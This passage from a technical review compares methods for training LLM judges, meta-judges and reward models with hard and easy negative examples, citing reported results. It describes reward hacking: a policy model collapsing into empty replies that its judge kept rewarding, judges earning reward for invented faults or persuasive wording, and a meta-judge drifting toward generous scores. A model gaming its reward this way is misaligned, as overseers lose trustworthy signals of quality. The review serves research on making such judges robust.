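The same Bradley-Terry formula is used to rate the judgments. The highest-rated judgment becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. A filter drops pairs whose chosen judgment is too long, because the meta-judge also favored longer judgments. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

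The meta-judge soon learned to rely on a simpler cue, even though this looks like a good source of hard negatives. Both judgments come from the same model and discuss the same answer, which is difficult for the judge to assess.

| What the meta-judge preferred | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment that awarded the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The judgment shown first, when both awarded the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |

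Giving a higher score doesn't make a judgment better. In the sunlight example, a meta-judge that favors higher scores would prefer "full marks" to "half a mark" regardless of the explanations. By the second round, a rule that picks the higher score would have matched almost all of the meta-judge's choices between judgments with different scores, so the rejected judgments had become easy negatives even though they were realistic.

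The meta-judge was not trained separately; it is the same network as the judge, so it changed when the judge did. In the first round it was slightly biased towards judgments that gave higher scores. The chosen judgments therefore probably gave higher scores on average, and training on them made the whole model more generous. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole numbers. Picking the answers with the most varied scores may have strengthened the bias, since it guaranteed that the judgments differed in the scores they gave, which was the feature the meta-judge was biased on.

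The third and fourth rounds trained the model only on answers. The paper attributes this to the persistent preference for first place, which hindered further improvement, and to the high scores, which made it harder to tell answers apart.

The method did improve the model's answers. After four rounds, they had a length-adjusted win rate of 39.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 35.5% for the same procedure without judge training. The model's judging improved less. It agreed with GPT-4's labels on 51.5% of 170 answer pairs before the first round and 55.1% after the second, a difference of six pairs.

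### Experts' grades of real judgments

Meta-Rewarding had nothing outside the model to correct its taste. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians. The judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 reads a proof, lists its faults and awards 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. In the first stage of training, its reward depended on the distance between its score and an expert's:

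R_score = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|.

This was the stage at which a judge could invent faults and still earn full reward. Experts therefore graded a set of the judge's own analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults in them were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades, using reinforcement learning and the same kind of reward. They then trained the judge further with

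R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 if not, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade.

The marking scheme in the sunlight example has the same three levels, so the formula applies directly. The correct mark is 0.5. The grades below for the reasoning are guesses at what an expert would give.

| Judgment of the wrong-speed answer | R_score | R_meta | Product |
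|---|---|---|---|
| Half a mark, because the speed has lost a zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half a mark, because the orbit is an ellipse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No marks, because the speed has lost a zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No marks, because the distance is given as 15 million kilometres | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No marks, because the recipe never states how much salt to use | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When only the verdict is scored, the remark about the ellipse gets the same score as the correct judgment, and the complaint about salt gets half that score. Ranking by the product puts the correct judgment first and the severe but accurate one second.

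The bad judgments here are the judge's own mistakes, and an expert labeled them as bad. The same judge wrote the good and bad analyses, so a difference in author's style can't identify the bad ones. A meta-verifier could still score well without checking the analyses if most of them were good. Before the new reward was added, the meta-verifier gave the judge's analyses an average grade of 0.85. If the experts' set had a similar average, a meta-verifier that gave every analysis full marks would have scored about 0.85 out of 1.

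After training with the new reward, the average grade for the judge's reasons rose to 0.96, and the judge's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced the average grades from before and after training. A judge trained on that reward should get higher grades from the meta-verifier whether or not its reasons have improved, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement until experts grade a fresh sample.

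Shao and colleagues have some outside support for their meta-verifier, because they later used it to replace experts in labeling proofs and report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. The judge writes several analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The remaining cases go to an expert or are thrown away. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training.

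It also keeps the data from becoming too easy. As the model that writes the proofs improves, its errors get subtler, and the judge starts to miss them on a first attempt. Those proofs go back into training. The method is weak against faults that no analysis mentions. Shao and colleagues argue, plausibly, that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, but this means the meta-verifier can catch invented faults more easily than missed ones.

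### Checking reasons against an expert's

A meta-judge's task is much easier when it can see an expert's assessment of the same answer. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models, each with an expert's verdict and a full analysis of the proof's errors. Their meta-judge, gpt-oss-120b, grades how well a judge's verdict and reasons agree with the expert's analysis. Its grades matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

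gpt-oss-120b is a poor judge of proofs, recognising only 38.7% of the invalid ones in the same collection. So a model that is poor at checking proofs can still check judgments of them if it is given an expert's assessment. This helps with training and testing, but not with a new proof that no expert has read.

Kong and colleagues scored 11 models twice, first on their verdicts alone and then on their verdicts and reasons together. When the reasons also had to be right, the share of invalid proofs that the models caught fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The proportion might be lower for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and dropped the easy ones, on which its verdict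 hardly varied.

They also trained a judge of proofs and tested it on 94 proofs kept out of training. The third row replaces a reward for the verdict with one that also covers the reasons, and each later row adds something to the row above it.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
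| More expert-labelled hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Correct proofs made by repairing flawed ones | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding the reasons improved the verdicts slightly, but on so small a test the 4.8-point gain is fewer than five proofs. The effects in the next two rows are larger. Most of the hard proofs contained errors, so the judge learned to reject more proofs overall, including correct ones. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check. Because these correct proofs resembled the flawed ones, the judge could no longer do well by leaning toward rejection.

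Wang, Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to everyday requests, using their lists of expert reasons as the reference. Their reward is also a product, of 1 or 0 for the verdict and a score for the reasons:

score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of the expert's reasons).

Precision at a given place in the judge's list is the share of reasons up to that point that match one of the expert's. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts its most important reasons first instead of after filler.

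Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like the experts'. With the combined reward, the judge named 37% of the experts' reasons, up from 25%. Its verdicts also improved over verdict-only training, by three points on RM-Bench and seven on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the benchmark of difficult questions on which the Self-Taught Evaluator's training had no visible effect. This is the best evidence here that grading the reasons makes a better judge of answers, and the improvement required no change to the rejected answers.

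Multiplying the rewards for the verdict and the explanation has a drawback, however, because a judge that finds the right fault but gives the wrong verdict gets no reward for finding it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, studied this in judges that decide whether an image matches its description. They prove that multiplying the rewards shrinks the training signal for the explanation roughly in proportion to the judge's accuracy. They instead treat the verdict and the explanation as separate tasks, each with its own reward. On a benchmark of image judging, this raised the score of a judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.671 to 0.680. The separate version also trains on extra copies of the flawed images, so the change in reward may not account for all of the gain.

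Zhang and colleagues also replaced the meta-judge with a rule. Their judge draws a box around the part of the picture that is wrong, and the reward is the overlap between that box and a reference box. Boxes scored 0.671 and written explanations 0.670, which is too close to support their description of boxes as better. The real advantage of boxes is speed, because computing the overlap takes about a thousandth of the time that a model needs to compare two explanations. The judge also can't raise its reward through persuasive wording, since the reward depends only on the overlap.

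A box records where the fault is, but not what it is. The equivalent for the wrong-speed answer would be underlining "30,000 kilometres per second". A judge that underlined it because it mistook the units for the error would get full credit.

### Data with judgments that are nearly right

Judgments with the right location but the wrong explanation are common enough to collect. For Pisupati and colleagues' Counsel dataset, data scientists reviewed 1,131 flags that model judges had raised for errors in the work of customer-service and coding agents. They marked 555 as "spot on", 289 as having the right location but poor reasoning, and 287 as flags that the judge should not have raised. About three quarters of the flags would therefore pass a test that checks only the location, and about a third of those have poor reasoning.

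By these counts, the two best judges score 84% and 87% on location, and 58% and 60% on location and reasoning together. These scores are a little below the paper's headline figures of 88% and 65%.

The 289 flags with poor reasoning are promising hard negatives for training a meta-judge. Several judges reviewed the same work, so a developer could look for steps that one judge flagged for the right reason and another flagged for the wrong reason. The two flags would share a verdict and location, so the meta-judge could distinguish them only by their explanations.

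A meta-judge could also use a flag's author as a shortcut here. GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort wrote 187 of the 287 flags that should not exist, but only 157 of the 555 good ones. A meta-judge that learned only to recognise which of the three judges had written a flag would prefer a random good flag to a random flag that should not exist about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. If the negative were instead a flag with poor reasoning, the best rule based only on authorship would be right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. In this collection, at least, authorship is less useful for identifying the harder negatives.

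Counsel covers only the steps that a judge flagged. It has no examples of a judge failing to flag a real error, so a meta-judge trained on it would learn about false alarms and bad explanations but not about missed errors.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts from philosophy and AI safety, where no answer key exists. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength. A critique is a judgment of an argument without a formal verdict, so the person who rates it acts as a meta-judge. To find difficult cases, the researchers had models write many critiques and picked from those on which their best model judges disagreed. They also included some bad critiques that these judges had rated highly.

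One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques begin almost identically, by accepting that the argument is valid but denying that it derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. The first says the moral premise is the one about what Aunt Dahlia believes, because it contains the word "ought". But that premise only reports a belief, and the raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall. The second says the moral premise is the one that all her beliefs are true, which does imply that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

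That pair is an excellent hard negative, but much of the collection is less useful. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and those are disproportionately weak. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by noticing these differences. A developer could guard against this by pairing only critiques of the same text by the same kind of author. But only 279 of the 442 texts have two or more rated critiques, and few of those have a good spread of strong and weak ones, so not many pairs would be left.

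## What can obviously irrelevant answers still teach?

Irrelevant negatives take no effort to produce, but a judge learns almost nothing from those it already rejects. The argument for using them is that some judges fail to reject them, and that training on them may be enough to fix this. The experiments below all concern judges of answers.

### Do reward models need the question?

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions, and the one with the highest reward counted as its answer. Xu and colleagues then repeated the selection with the problem removed from the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

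| Reward model | No selection | Problem shown | Problem removed | Wrong problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the problem reduced the Skywork models' gain from selection by less than half a point, but that gain was only two or three points to begin with. The Llama models gained much more from selection, and removing the problem eliminated roughly a quarter of that gain. A written solution usually repeats the quantities it needs, so a reward model can often work out what the problem was. It can also spot an algebra mistake without knowing the problem.

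The last column complicates the claim that the problem matters little. Every candidate solution is wrong when paired with the wrong problem, so a judge that relied on the problem would give them all low scores and choose more or less at random. The Llama models did roughly this, with results slightly below the level without selection. A model that ignored the problem would have kept its whole gain. The small Skywork model kept about half, so it is the best example here of a judge that relies mostly on the solution.

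Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each problem with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, this changed the rewards more than removing the problem did. They take this as a sign that the models check for consistency without understanding. But a solution to the original problem is wrong for the new numbers, so a good judge's score should change too.

More recent evidence suggests that most reward models do use the question. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) paired each reply with the request it answered and with four other random requests, then scored each pairing. Six released reward models, all with seven to eight billion parameters, scored the right pairing highest 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When a fixed polite sentence replaced the reply, the right request scored highest only about 20% of the time, so the models were responding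 to the match between request and reply, not just to the request.

For five of the six models, pairing a reply with a random request lowered its score by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations. Pairing it with a different request on a related subject lowered it by 1.8 to 2.6. For the sixth model, from the Tulu 3 family, the drop was only 1.1 in both cases, and this was the model that reached 88%. Answers to random questions are already easy negatives for most of these models, but the Tulu model might still learn something from them.

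### Why ordinary pairs never test relevance

Both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the same question, so relevance seldom distinguishes them. The judge with two weights, a for topic match and b for correctness, learned mostly about topic when every rejected answer was off-topic, like a pasta recipe. If it is trained only on ordinary pairs, it can have the opposite problem and learn little about topic.

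Suppose both answers in every training pair match the topic equally well, and the chosen answer scores 0.2 higher on correctness. The topic terms cancel, so the margin is 0.2b and training never changes a. If b is 10, the margin is 2, and the judge gives the chosen answer an 88% chance of being right on every training pair.

If a started at zero, however, this judge gives no credit for being on topic. Suppose the question is about sunlight, and the judge compares a flawless pasta recipe (correctness 1) with an explanation of sunlight that contains a small mistake (correctness 0.9). It scores the recipe higher by 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the recipe.

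Two training steps of size 1 on that pair, with the explanation labelled as better, reverse the verdict. They raise a from 0 to about 1.3 and lower b from 10 to about 9.87. So the repair is quick and barely affects the rest of the judge, but it doesn't improve how well the judge assesses correctness.

A real judge starts from a language model that already encodes much about relevance, so its a is unlikely to be zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 6,667 ordinary pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It still scored replies about 2.0 standard deviations lower when they were paired with a random request. The penalty was larger, about 2.8, when the same model was trained to predict each reply's rating. Training on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't necessarily produce a judge that ignores the question, although it allows for one.

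### Borrowing answers from other questions

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, filled this gap with answers taken from other questions. RRM stands for "robust reward model". Their argument starts from a causal diagram, which splits the influences on a preference label into two:

- **S** depends on the prompt and both answers, and measures how much better one answer meets the prompt's needs.
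- **A** depends on the answers alone, and covers features such as length, formatting and stock phrases.

In a good judge, an arrow runs from S to the label, but none runs from A to the label. Ordinary training data can't always show whether A affects the label. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a judge can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer. If A and S always rise and fall together, no amount of such data will separate their effects.

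The remedy combines each example with two others chosen at random. This gives one prompt with its own two answers and four borrowed ones. Six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. A simple rule labels the other 14:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers meets a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer wins.
- In six pairs, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

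In the added pairs, when the question is about sunlight, the answer with the wrong speed beats the pasta recipe, and two pasta recipes tie. When the question is about pasta, the same answer loses to the recipe, even though its length and formatting haven't changed. So features of the answers' text alone don't predict the winner in these pairs. The original pairs are still in the data, so the old shortcuts become much less reliable but don't disappear.

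The rule assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. This assumption fails when someone asks for something dangerous and the rejected answer provides it. The rule then ranks that answer above an irrelevant but harmless recipe.

Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary judge, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, on about 700,000 pairs. They expected most of the added pairs to be too easy to learn from, so they ran this judge on a random half of them and kept only those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, so they kept about a third of the added pairs they checked.

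Before the new training began, this filter removed the pairs that the judge already ranked correctly with high confidence. The remaining pairs would look absurdly easy to a person, but this judge still ranked them wrongly or with low confidence. RRM is therefore evidence only that irrelevant answers are useful for training when the judge still has trouble with them.

On RewardBench, the new judge's accuracy on Chat Hard was 65.6%, compared with 51.5% for the ordinary one. Accuracy on Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so the doubtful labels on dangerous requests don't seem to have done much harm. On Reasoning it fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve there but not why it fell.

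They also used each judge to pick training pairs for a chatbot, then compared the chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. They included ODIN, a judge designed to ignore only length, as a baseline.

| Judge that picked the pairs | MT-Bench score | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
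| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |

The length-adjusted win rate rose by 19 points but the plain one by only two, so the main change was that the chatbot's answers became much shorter but stayed about as appealing. ODIN achieved most of the same gain by correcting for length alone. Much of what the judge learned from the irrelevant answers therefore seems to be that longer isn't better, which is useful but isn't about relevance.

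Removing the ties made almost no difference. Comparisons between a prompt's own answer and an obviously irrelevant one borrowed from another prompt were enough to produce nearly all of the improvement.

The method also weakened a shortcut unrelated to length. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to about a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, then added the same phrase to some of the candidates each judge chose from. The RRM judge picked candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary judge did.

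### Ties next to an unrelated question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses irrelevance differently. Its method, Crome, adds two kinds of pair to the training data.

To make the first kind of pair, a language model lists five qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The wrong-speed answer would fit here, as a good answer made less accurate. Most of these pairs are closer to hard negatives than to easy ones.

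For the second kind, Crome takes two answers to the same question, puts them next to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. The correct sunlight answer and the wrong-speed one would tie next to a question about pasta, since neither is any use to the cook. The loss for a tie is

loss = −½ × [log σ(margin) + log σ(−margin)],

and its slope with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − ½. The slope is zero when the judge has no preference, 0.38 at a margin of 2, and close to 0.5 at a margin of 6. A tie therefore pushes harder the more strongly the judge prefers one of the answers, whereas the push from an easy preference pair fades as the margin grows.

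None of these added pairs has an irrelevant answer losing to a relevant one. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a contrast teaches a judge a basic sense of relevance but is too broad to teach it about individual qualities.

The Crome paper compares Crome with an ordinary judge and with its own version of RRM, all based on about 60,000 original pairs. Some judges compared two answers directly, and others scored each answer separately. The table gives accuracy on two RewardBench categories for the ordinary judge, RRM and Crome, in that order.

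| Judge | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, compares | 63.6 / 71.1 / 72.3 | 85.9 / 87.3 / 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scores | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 | 91.2 / 94.4 / 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compares | 52.9 / 64.8 / 61.7 | 88.7 / 90.9 / 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 | 79.4 / 82.7 / 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, compares | 33.3 / 43.8 / 50.0 | 46.7 / 79.4 / 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scores | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 | 79.3 / 73.4 / 83.5 |

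Crome beat RRM on both Reasoning and Safety in all six rows, with margins of 6 to 12 points on Safety. On Chat Hard, the category with the most trick questions, each method won three rows. RRM's borrowed answers therefore did about as well there as Crome's rewritten ones, and they took much less work to make.

To separate the effects of Crome's two kinds of pair, Srivastava and colleagues trained a version without any ties. It did worse than every version with ties on RewardBench and reWordBench. The latter alters RewardBench's items in ways that shouldn't change the verdict, such as paraphrases and typing errors. They also tried other kinds of tie, such as between an answer and its paraphrase. Ties between answers shown with an unrelated question gave the best result on RewardBench overall and on Chat Hard.

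This is the best evidence that irrelevant material can add something to hard negatives. But every version in the comparison included the rewritten answers, so we can't tell what the ties would do alone. Crome also uses RRM's filter, so its ties are those on which a first judge had an unjustified preference.

### Replies with no content

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a model in reinforcement learning collapsed into very short, empty replies and its judge kept rewarding them. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply agreed with it.

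In a test of empty replies across five sets of questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters accepted about 80% of them on average, GPT-4o about 15% and o1 about 6%. Larger judges were not always better at rejecting them. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 67%, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 13%.

Showing the judge the question seems to have contributed to these errors. On school mathematics, the large Qwen model accepted 88% of the empty replies when it saw the question and none when it saw only the reply and the correct answer. Perhaps a judge that can solve the problem is worse at telling whether the reply has solved it.

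To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers already labelled right or wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the same questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. Like the empty reply about sunlight, such a sentence is usually on topic but doesn't answer the question. The table compares three judges based on the small Qwen model. VerifyBench and its harder version test whether a judge can tell if an answer agrees with the correct one.

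| Training | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| 160,000 labelled answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Ordinary training had already removed most of the judge's errors, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest. The empty replies in the test did not appear in the training data, so the judge hadn't simply memorised them. The extra negatives also didn't make it reject too much, as its agreement with human verdicts hardly changed (0.91 before, 0.90 after, where 1 is perfect).

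### Do the gains reach close comparisons?

Trivial negatives can fix a judge's failures on trivial inputs with little effort. It is less clear that they help the judge choose between two reasonable answers to the same question.

The best sign that irrelevant answers might still teach a judge something is Chat Hard, where RRM beat the ordinary judge in all six of Srivastava and colleagues' comparisons, by 7 to 13 points. But better checking of relevance could account for the whole gain, since 13 points is about 61 pairs, and in 134 of the category's 456 pairs the rejected reply suits a similar but different request. That would still be useful, because it would mean that practice on pasta recipes helps a judge reject the distance answer, but it wouldn't show that the judge had got better at finding a lost zero.

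Reasoning is a better test of that, since some of its pairs differ by only a token or two. RRM beat the ordinary judge by 1.4 to 3.3 points in four of the six comparisons. In the fifth it gained 33 points, but the ordinary judge had scored below chance, and in the sixth it lost 6. Liu and colleagues' own judge lost 4. Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of judge three times each, and for both kinds the ordinary judge's score varied by more than a point between runs, so the small gains are not very convincing.

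Srivastava and colleagues also tested the larger Gemma judges on ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt, held out from the collection that supplied the training data. RRM raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.2% for the judge that compares answers, and from 74.6% to 74.8% for the one that scores them separately. These figures may understate what RRM learned, because a judge that relies less on length loses an advantage wherever length still predicts the label.

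Crome's larger gains on Reasoning came from a mixture that included hard negatives, and some of those gains may be due to the stronger model that wrote them. The truncated answers raised accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard by 1.9 points and lowered it on the ordinary VerifyBench by about half a point. Retraining the same judge might change either score by that much.

The usual training data for meta-judges has the same gap, since both judgments in a pair concern the same answer. A developer could adapt the test from *Poolwise* by scoring each judgment next to its own answer and next to four others. If the right pairing scores highest 99% of the time, the meta-judge has little left to learn from negatives like the complaint about salt. If it does so only 70% of the time, adding some judgments of other answers as negatives would be an obvious and easy thing to try.

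Ties might also help reduce a meta-judge's preference for high scores. In Meta-Rewarding, the meta-judge came to prefer the judgment with the higher score in almost every case. A developer could place two judgments with different scores next to an answer that neither discusses, and label the pair a tie. The judgments would have to be specific, because a bare "half a mark" might happen to be right for the new answer.

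## When do harder negatives make a judge worse?

A judge soon stops learning from irrelevant answers, so a developer who wants it to handle close comparisons needs harder negatives. But harder negatives are mislabeled more often, some training methods handle near-identical texts poorly, and the process that makes the negatives can leave a cue that the judge learns in place of quality. Much of the evidence comes from document search and question-answering models. Two of the projects below trained judges, one of image descriptions and one of video clips, but none trained a meta-judge.

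### Closer pairs have more wrong labels

Suppose that every answer has a true quality, and that a labeller picks the better answer in a pair with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in quality. The labeller then mislabels a share 1 − σ(gap) of pairs with that gap. When the judge's margin is still zero, each label pushes it by 0.5, in the right direction if the label is correct and in the wrong direction otherwise, so the average push is σ(gap) − 0.5.

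| Gap in quality | Wrong labels | Average push in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.02 |

With perfect labels, the push would be 0.50 in every row. At this stage, random errors mostly waste effort, because the average push still points the right way. They do more damage later, because the Bradley-Terry loss pushes hardest on pairs that the judge seems to get wrong. Once the judge rightly prefers an answer by a margin of 2, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a wrong one with 0.88, so one wrong label cancels about seven correct ones.

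Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *VA-Judger* while building a judge that compares two video clips with sound. Each easy pair had one clip from a weak generator and one from a much stronger generator. In each hard pair, the same generator made both clips from the same request, using different random seeds. In two pilots of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of preferences in the pilot for the easy stage and 60% in the pilot for the hard pairs. On the table's scale, the gap fell from 1.4 to 0.4. With 200 pairs, the 60% could be anything from about 53% to 67%. Some of the drop may also reflect disagreement between people about the hard pairs, rather than errors by Gemini.

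Huang and colleagues therefore used Gemini to label the 4,390 easy pairs and people to label all 9,146 hard ones. The people also marked which of five qualities, such as sound quality or match to the request, had decided their choice. Gemini still wrote the judgments used to train the judge, but the researchers kept a judgment only if it chose the same clip as the person and scored that clip higher on every quality the person had marked. Just under half of the hard pairs, 4,436, passed this filter. After all its training, the judge agreed with people on 66% of 250 new hard pairs, up from 55%. The researchers did not train a version of the judge on Gemini's own labels for the hard pairs, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from the human labels.

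Selecting hard pairs by where the current judge disagrees with the label also raises the share of wrong labels. If 5% of 10,000 pairs are mislabelled and the judge finds the better answer 90% of the time, it disagrees with the label on 950 correctly labelled pairs and 450 mislabelled ones, so almost a third of these "hard" pairs have the wrong label. The method gets worse as the judge improves. At 98% accuracy, the figures become 190 and 490, and the share of wrong labels rises to 72%. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled pairs. The two answers in a mislabelled pair are probably closer in quality than average, which would reduce the effect.

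### What happens when someone corrects the labels

Developers of search models have had this problem for years. Each training example has a query, one or more relevant passages and a list of hard negatives, usually passages that an existing search system ranked highly. Nobody has checked most of these negatives for relevance. For MS MARCO, the largest collection of this kind in the study below, assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and developers treat every other passage as irrelevant.

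Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives and GPT-4o to check what it found. In MS MARCO, 326,301 of 485,823 queries had at least one such passage. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In a collection about scientific papers, the share was only 3%. Even in MS MARCO, only roughly one hard negative in twenty was relevant, because each query has about 25 of them and most affected queries had just one or two relevant passages.

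Some of the labelling errors are serious. One query asks when the premier professional ice hockey league was established. A passage labelled relevant gives 1997, the year a single team was founded, while a passage labelled negative gives the correct year, 1917. Training on this pair teaches the model to prefer the wrong answer.

Thakur and colleagues then compared several ways to deal with the passages GPT-4o had found. The table gives average scores on seven test collections unlike the training data. Scores are higher when a search model puts relevant documents near the top of its first ten results, and a perfect score is 1.

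| Treatment of the suspect passages | E5, 110 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Left as negatives | 0.425 | 0.441 |
| Whole query removed | 0.423 | – |
| Passages removed | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| Passages relabelled as relevant | 0.445 | 0.454 |

Removing the wrong labels brought less than a third of the gain for the small model and made the larger one slightly worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more relevant passages to learn from, and the harm from mislabelled negatives looks smaller than the headline suggests.

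The corrections were unreliable. On 670 query-passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one query asks whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. Even so, relabelling also raised a reranker's score on the same seven collections from 0.479 to 0.497. A reranker reads a query and a passage together and scores how well they match, so it is the model here most similar to a reward model.

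A meta-judge's developer can't copy this remedy exactly, because a preference pair has no long list of candidates to search for extra good ones. Perhaps the simplest option is to have two experts compare the judgments in each close pair, and to leave the pair out or call it a tie when they disagree. The developer would lose some of the hardest pairs, but that seems worthwhile if 40% of the labels would otherwise be wrong.

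### Hard to tell apart, or barely worse?

Harder negatives may hurt training even when the labels are correct. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers rated by language models. It split the pairs into three groups by the gap between the two ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the gap, the better the trained model's answers were.

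They blame a known weakness of DPO called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen text has changed relative to that of the rejected text, so training can reduce the loss by making both texts less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen text falls by 2 and that of the rejected text falls by 12. The margin rises from 0 to 1 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen text. This happens more easily when the two texts are nearly the same, because a training step that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

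The proposed fix, MixDPO, trains on pairs in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO until the gap falls below 0.5, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the last 7,387 pairs, which trains the model only to write the chosen answer. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another test of this kind, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depend on how many pairs get supervised fine-tuning. When about half of them did, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8%, well below plain DPO.

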